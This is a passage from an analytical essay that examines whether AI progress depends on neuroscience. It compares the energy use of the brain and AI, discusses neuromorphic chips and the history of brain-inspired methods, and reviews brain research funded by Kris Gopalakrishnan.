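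Gopalakrishnan's comparison, though, was "for the same amount of work", and for short pieces of writing his claim was out of date by 2025. Someone typing 40 words a minute without stopping to think can write about 29 words in 43 seconds, while a chatbot's answer can run to several hundred. If a person needs ten minutes to write the same answer, their brain uses 3.3 watt-hours, about 14 times as much as Gemini. This overstates the energy the brain uses for writing a little, because the brain also controls posture and breathing, but it leaves out the energy used by the rest of the body and the laptop.

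AI may still use more energy than the brain on longer jobs. An AI agent works through many steps and keeps rereading what it has already done, so it can use far more energy than a single prompt. The median project in the Remote Labor Index took a professional 11.5 hours, during which the brain would use 230 watt-hours. An agent would use that much in about 960 median Gemini prompts, which is not many for a large project. Even the best agent still fails on most of these projects, using energy without completing the work.

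### Chips that borrow from nerve cells

Ganguli traces the brain's efficiency to the way it computes. A digital chip represents numbers as bits and has to switch them quickly and reliably at every step, which takes a lot of energy because of the laws of thermodynamics. Nerve cells use slow, unreliable steps and still reach an answer in time. They also add signals directly as voltages, whereas a digital chip needs a complicated circuit to add two numbers.

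Neuromorphic hardware, which imitates features of nerve cells, tries to make similar savings. In an ordinary chip, the memory that stores a network's connection strengths is separate from the circuits that do the arithmetic. To produce an answer, the chip has to fetch billions of these numbers, and moving a number often takes more energy than multiplying it. Some neuromorphic chips avoid the journey by storing each connection strength as the conductance of a tiny component, meaning how easily current flows through it. When a voltage representing the input reaches the component, the current that comes out equals the voltage multiplied by the conductance. If several components share an output wire, their currents add up:

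I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + G₃V₃ + …

Here I is the total current, and G and V are the conductance and voltage of each component. A unit in a neural network does the same multiplying and adding. A layer with n inputs and n outputs needs n² multiplications, and a grid of these components does them all at once. Other neuromorphic chips save energy by computing only when a signal arrives, so inactive parts use very little.

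At IISc in Bengaluru, a team led by Sreetosh Goswami has built a device of the first kind from a molecular film. GIXtools' *New brain-on-a-chip platform to deliver 460x efficiency boost for AI tasks* reports that the device has 16,500 conductance levels, equivalent to about 14 bits of precision. It performs 4.1 trillion operations a second per watt, which the article says makes it 460 times as efficient as an 18-core Intel Haswell processor and 220 times as efficient as Nvidia's K80.

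Both of those chips date from 2014. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, can do about 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations a second per watt, which would reduce the device's lead to about threefold. The lead may be even smaller, because the 4.1 trillion figure covers only the part that multiplies, and a complete system also uses energy to turn currents back into digital numbers. The team has used the device to recreate a space-telescope image on a tabletop computer, a much smaller task than running a large language model. Goswami expected a finished chip within two to three years, and wants it to work alongside ordinary processors, not replace them.

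### Better algorithms on ordinary chips

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the former Intel executive Nivruthi Rai asked Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist and early investor in OpenAI, whether AI needed neuromorphic designs. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Invest India Fireside Chat* (2026), Khosla replied that this was "looking at the past, not at the future", and that better algorithms could make the expected shortage of power much less severe. He said Sam Altman had told him that morning that the price of using AI had fallen 1,000-fold in 18 months.

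Khosla's figure is plausible for tasks AI could already do, but not for AI use in general. The Batch reports that scoring 88% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, cost about $4,500 a puzzle in late 2024. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for about $12 a puzzle, roughly 390 times less. At that rate, the price would fall more than 1,000-fold in 18 months. But the price of the newest models has gone up. OpenAI charged $14 per million output tokens for GPT-5.2 and $30 for GPT-5.5 a few months later, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*.

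Price also depends on competition and profit margins, so it doesn't measure energy use either. The technical gains are smaller but still large. The Decoder reports that V4-Pro needs 27% of its predecessor's computation to handle a million tokens of text. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, the Chinese company Moonshot says it made training about 2.5 times as efficient with its latest large model. Ordinary chips are improving too. NVIDIA says its GB200 system delivers 30 times the performance per watt of its older H200 when running V4-Pro. NVIDIA sells both systems, and its figure is probably for favourable conditions, but even a third of that gain would exceed the IISc device's likely lead over an H100.

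Using less energy per answer may not reduce AI's total energy use, however. Khosla himself expects use to "go up through the roof" as costs fall. Rai said that the world's data centres already have 80 gigawatts of capacity, which she expected to double in three years. That would power 4 billion human brains, about half the world's total, at the current capacity, although data centres do much besides AI. If use grows faster than efficiency, Gopalakrishnan's complaint about power will still apply to the industry as a whole, even where AI needs less energy than a person to write a single answer.

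## Does progress in AI depend on understanding the brain?

Gopalakrishnan's fourth premise is that knowledge of how the brain works will supply the methods AI lacks. Most of the reductions in AI's data and energy use so far have come from ordinary engineering. He could reply that AI's big ideas came from the brain in the first place, and some did. But most of those ideas were borrowed long ago, their connection to the brain is often looser than people assume, and the design behind today's language models draws very little on neuroscience.

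### "Binary and logic"

In 2016 Gopalakrishnan told Krishnan that the scientists behind the digital computer thought the brain worked by "binary and logic". If an idea about how the brain works had already led to one revolution in computing, another revolution might follow.

The picture came from Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a logician. In a 1943 paper they treated a nerve cell as a switch that is either on (1) or off (0) and comes on if enough of its inputs are on:

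output = 1 if x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≥ θ, otherwise 0

Each x is an input, and θ is the cell's threshold. With two inputs, a threshold of 2 gives the logical operation "and", and a threshold of 1 gives "or". Another kind of input stops the cell from firing, which gives "not". A network of such cells can therefore evaluate any statement in basic logic.

Two years later, the mathematician John von Neumann wrote a report on the design that most computers still follow, with programs and data in the same memory. It cited only McCulloch and Pitts. Historians writing in Communications of the ACM say he drew circuits in a notation based on the pair's neurons and called the machine's main parts "organs". He considered the nervous system "prima facie digital", according to The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*.

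Gopalakrishnan is right about what von Neumann thought, but the digital computer didn't depend on those ideas. Claude Shannon had already shown that digital circuits are equivalent to logical statements, so an engineer could arrive at "binary and logic" without thinking about nerve cells. ENIAC, the first programmable electronic computer, was well under way before von Neumann joined its team, and it used decimal numbers. The neuron model could even make computers harder to explain. Calvin Mooers, who was working on a computer for the US Navy, recalled that his team couldn't follow von Neumann's explanation in McCulloch and Pitts's symbols and would have understood the language of electronics better.

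The picture was also much too simple, because real brains contain many kinds of cell. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) suggests that this variety could still show engineers how to improve AI, but computers made of on-off switches worked without it. The precedent shows that a rough idea about the brain can help someone think about a machine, but it is poor evidence that engineers need an accurate one.

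### What AI borrowed

The most important idea AI researchers took from the study of the brain is that a network can store information in the strengths of its connections. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt used this idea in the perceptron, an early learning machine, and every large language model still relies on it. But backpropagation, the usual method of working out which connections to adjust, comes from calculus.

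Image recognition drew on more specific findings about the brain. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that individual cells in the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes, respond to light in particular parts of the field of view. Kunihiko Fukushima based a neural network on their work in 1980, and in 1989 LeCun and colleagues trained a practical version to read handwritten digits. Networks of this kind came to dominate computer vision.

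Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, found that the networks contradicted the original recordings. An image network applies the same small detector across the whole picture, whereas the cells varied from place to place, with some responding to an area 4 degrees across and others to one of 10 degrees. Reusing one detector was inaccurate, but it made the method practical by reducing how much the network had to learn. A detector covering 5 × 5 pixels has 25 connection strengths and fits into a picture 28 pixels square in 576 positions. If each position had its own strengths, more like the brain, the network would have to learn 14,400 numbers instead of 25.

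In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, ideas went both ways. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto wanted to explain how animals learn and also to build machines that could do it. In their best-known method, temporal difference learning, the program predicts how much reward lies ahead and corrects the prediction at each step by an error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the reward the program expected from its last situation, r is the reward it has just received, and V(s′) is what it expects from its new situation. The number γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If δ is positive, things are going better than expected and the program raises its estimate.

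Gershman points out that Sutton and Barto wrote about animal conditioning in 1981 and again in 1990, using largely the same data, but only the later work included this method. In between, they had come to understand the mathematical problem better. This theory from machine learning later helped explain the brain. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz and colleagues reported that dopamine cells in monkeys behave much like δ, firing more when a reward is better than predicted and less when an expected reward fails to arrive.

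Some AI techniques credited to neuroscience may resemble the brain only by coincidence. The Transmitter's essay links dropout, which switches off random units during training, to the failure of some signals to cross between nerve cells. But the researchers who introduced dropout compared it with sexual reproduction, which keeps breaking up combinations of genes.

Renato Duarte, a researcher at the University of Coimbra, used citations to trace what neuroscience and AI take from each other. In *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (The Transmitter, 2026), he concludes that the connection is real and growing, but narrow. Neuroscience mostly gets tools from AI, and much of what AI gets from neuroscience is classical concepts. He writes that the machinery behind AI's recent achievements owes neuroscience "surprisingly little."

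Two commentaries, summarised on The Transmitter's *Machine learning* page, dispute this. One argues that the number of brain-inspired AI papers is rising and that many design choices in current AI resemble the brain. The other argues that citations miss the people who carried ideas between the fields. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, studied psychology, and Hassabis has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience. Such a background can shape which problems a researcher considers worth working on, and citations would not record that influence. But it is harder to show that a particular discovery about the brain led either of them to a particular method.

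### How a transformer works

Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind large language models, in 2017. Until then, the leading designs for language were recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and carry a summary forward through loops, somewhat as circuits in the brain do. They were hard to train on long passages because the error signal shrank or grew out of control on its way back to the earlier words. Each step also depended on the result of the previous one, so the networks couldn't take full advantage of modern chips, which can do many calculations at once.

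A transformer takes in all the words of a passage together. For each word, it calculates three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one word's query by another word's key to get a score for how much the second matters to the first. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average the values:

new version of word i = wᵢ₁v₁ + wᵢ₂v₂ + wᵢ₃v₃ + …

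Here v₁ is the value of the first word and wᵢ₁ is the weight that word i gives it. In "Priya thanked the nurse because she had stayed late", a large weight between "she" and "nurse" would help the model work out who stayed late.

Engineers call this "attention", but most neuroscientists mean something else by the word. According to The Transmitter's essay, the calculation multiplies two sets of signals by each other, which would be awkward to do with nerve cells. A transformer also has no loops or internal way to track time, so each word needs a label giving its position.

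Even Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist and one of the strongest advocates of learning from the brain, describes transformers as almost a counterexample to his field's successes in a podcast transcript from The Transmitter (2024). Scaling doesn't help his case either. Researchers discovered its benefits by training models of different sizes and measuring their errors, using chips that grew out of video-game graphics.

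The transformer may turn out to resemble the brain. Neuroskeptic (2026) argues in *Why Neuroscientists Should Take Transformers Seriously* that it is the best available model of higher abilities such as language and reasoning, although few neurobiologists use it as one. If the transformer does resemble the brain, engineers did not need to understand the brain first to find something it does, which would count against premise 4.

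### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument against relying on human insight in AI is "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Sutton, the co-inventor of temporal difference learning. He concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use more computing eventually beat methods that build in what people know. In chess, researchers had tried to program the understanding of strong players, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion mainly by searching enormous numbers of moves. Sutton found the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

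His explanation is that built-in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but the gains level off. Meanwhile computing gets cheaper, and search and learning keep improving with more of it. The built-in knowledge may then get in the way because it makes the program too complicated to benefit from the extra computing.

Sutton's lesson counts against some uses of neuroscience more than others. Copying the brain's finished structure, such as its division into areas for different jobs, means building in a particular solution. A learning rule taken from the brain would avoid this, and if it improved faster with more computing, it would be what Sutton recommends. In his 2017 essay, Gopalakrishnan mostly hoped that knowledge of the brain's structure would help engineers restructure their models, which is the riskier approach.

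AI's progress since 2019 supports Sutton's view. The gains in language, mathematics and the use of software came with larger models and more training, without any major discovery about the brain. But the comparison isn't fair, because companies have spent vastly more on scaling than on ideas from neuroscience. A brain-inspired method that needed the same investment before it worked well might never have received it.

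Some neuroscientists now want to apply the lesson to their own data. An article summarised on The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* page calls for training large models on vast amounts of information about the brain. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) describes a disagreement with others who doubt that models which predict the brain's responses will explain how it works. If the doubters are right, neuroscience could get much better at prediction without providing the understanding Gopalakrishnan hopes for.

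### The case for neuroscience

Most advocates of brain research claim that it can help AI progress, not that AI can't progress without it. Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues argued in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* that better understanding of brains "could play a vital role" in building intelligent machines. Zador, Richards and colleagues went further in *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022), calling for investment in basic research in "NeuroAI", the overlap between neuroscience and AI, to speed up progress. The paper's 27 authors included LeCun, Ganguli and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning.

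They argued that language and games are recent human specialities, whereas animals have had hundreds of millions of years to evolve ways of moving around and coping with the physical world. These older abilities were harder to reproduce in AI. They therefore proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal would have to match the living one, for example by building a dam as well as a beaver does. Neuroscientists would help by finding out how animals do such things.

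They identified a real weakness, since AI in 2026 still handles the physical world much less reliably than text. But we can't infer from the weakness what will fix it. The language models that can now control a simulated humanoid improved through general training, not through studies of how animals move.

More specific proposals concern what a brain tries to learn. Adam Marblestone, who co-wrote the paper, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the brain's secret may lie in its reward functions, which determine what counts as success, rather than in its architecture. A language model starts with one simple goal, predicting the next word, whereas evolution may have given animals many goals that steer them towards useful things to learn. The Transmitter's *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026) applies a similar idea to safety, pointing out that a few basic wants keep control over a much larger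 thinking system. These ideas don't conflict with "The Bitter Lesson", because they affect how a system learns and leave what it knows to training. They are still hypotheses, though. Marblestone said he didn't know the answer and that neuroscience needed better technology to find it.

That could take a long time. David Sussillo, who also co-wrote the paper, has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs. He discussed the two fields in The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start* (October 2026). According to its caption, AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience "may still unveil secrets for AI" in the long term. If Hassabis's forecast of general AI within five to eight years is right, those insights may come too late to be necessary, though they would matter more if progress stalled.

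The past decade gives some idea of the pace of brain research. In *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, Mineault (2026) looked back at predictions from 2014, about when Gopalakrishnan began funding the field. The Allen Institute in Seattle delivered the detailed brain atlases it had promised. Europe's Human Brain Project, a billion-euro effort to simulate whole brains, did much worse. It lost its leader in 2015 and shifted partly towards building databases and software. Mineault thinks its focus on simulation was a mistake, because scientists had not yet measured many of the details they wanted to simulate.

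Even a perfect map of the brain's connections might not be enough to understand how the brain works. The Transmitter's essay points out that engineers know every connection in ChatGPT but still don't deeply understand it. A brain is harder to measure and experiment on.

### Birds and aircraft

In his 2017 essay, Gopalakrishnan compares AI with flight. He notes that aircraft wings do not copy birds' wings exactly and hopes for wings that adapt to conditions as a bird's do. Critics use the same comparison to argue that copying nature is unnecessary. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, for example, write in their standard AI textbook that artificial flight succeeded because people stopped imitating birds and studied aerodynamics.

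The Wright brothers' own accounts support both sides. Wilbur wrote in 1900 that buzzards seemed to recover their balance by twisting the tips of their wings, and the brothers' aircraft also twisted its wings to stay balanced. But Orville wrote in 1941 that he couldn't think of anything they had first learned from birds. He said they worked out a principle and then watched to see whether birds used it. Aircraft makers soon replaced the twisting wings with hinged flaps.

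Gershman recommends a similar role for neuroscience. If engineers invent a method and neuroscientists then find evidence of it in the brain, he considers it a good sign that the method is worth pursuing. He doubts that researchers can read a new method directly from recordings of nerve cells, because they first have to know what sort of pattern to look for. Many of the theories they use for this, including information theory, came from outside biology.

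Birds proved that flight was possible, as the brain does for intelligence, but neither example shows engineers how to build a machine that can do the same. The critics' version of the comparison also has a weakness, because the Wrights could measure lift and drag in a wind tunnel, while AI researchers have no comparable theory of general intelligence and so can't be sure they already know the important principles.

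Gopalakrishnan's comparison to an adaptive wing is also better than the critics allow, at least for his claim about efficiency. Aircraft flew for a century with fairly stiff wings, but a wing that changed shape in flight might save fuel. Brain research could likewise improve AI that already works.

### The research he funds

Krishnan reported that by January 2016 Gopalakrishnan had provided ₹225 crore (2.25 billion rupees) for a brain centre at IISc. The centre's goals, according to IISc's *Centre for Brain Research* page, are to preserve mental abilities in old age and reduce the burden of brain disease, so its work doesn't test whether AI needs neuroscience.

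Gopalakrishnan's Centre for Computational Brain Research at IIT Madras began with three professorships, each with an endowment of ₹10 crore. According to IIT Madras' *Research work at CCBR*, he wanted India to develop "new paradigms of computing" from an understanding of the brain. One of the first professors, the engineer Anand Raghunathan, planned to use knowledge of brain circuits to improve chips and learning algorithms. He said that Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, probably used more than 20,000 watts. In Purdue University's *Purdue professor in India is part of team unraveling how the brain* (2015), he said the work was in its "early stages".

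In his foreword to the first co-processor report from itihaasa Research and Digital, Gopalakrishnan credits the professorships he funds at IIT Madras and IISc with journal papers, research projects and computational tools. He doesn't mention any improvement in AI, and no method used in today's leading models is known to have come from the Madras centre.

IIT Madras also houses the Sudha Gopalakrishnan Brain Centre, which opened in 2022 to map human brains cell by cell. Its main result so far is ANCHOR, a three-dimensional atlas that covers more than 200 structures in the brainstem. Pande (2026) reports that nearly a quarter of the centre's staff of over 200 are computing and AI experts, who process its enormous images. The atlas may help doctors aim treatments more precisely. AI is helping the centre map the brain, but this work has not led to better AI so far.

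The Brain, Computation and Data Science group at IISc has more than 20 faculty members from different departments. S. P. Arun, a vision researcher on its co-processor project, has produced one modest result of the kind Gopalakrishnan hopes for. He and R. T. Pramod found that people see symmetrical objects as more different from one another than image-recognition programs predicted. When they added measures of symmetry to a leading network, its accuracy rose by 1 to 10 per cent across categories. The finding came from testing people's perception rather than studying their brain cells, and Gopalakrishnan's trust may not have funded it.

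The group's largest project is the brain co-processor, which IISc launched on 4 March with money from the trust (IISc, 2026). The device is meant to help people reach for and grasp objects again after a stroke. It will respond to the person's intended movements with electrical stimulation or with feedback they can see, hear or feel. The plan in the March 2026 report from itihaasa Research and Digital allows five years for a version that needs no surgery and another five for an implant. In his foreword to the report, Gopalakrishnan writes about building tools to repair the brain, not about improving AI.

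The project could still produce something useful for computing, because two of its six initial sub-projects are developing neuromorphic chips. One team, which includes Sreetosh Goswami, plans to build a complete chip using the technology in his molecular device, run deep learning on it, and compare its speed and energy use with those of existing hardware. If the chip clearly outperformed that hardware, the result would support Gopalakrishnan's modest claim about efficiency, but not his stronger claim about general AI.
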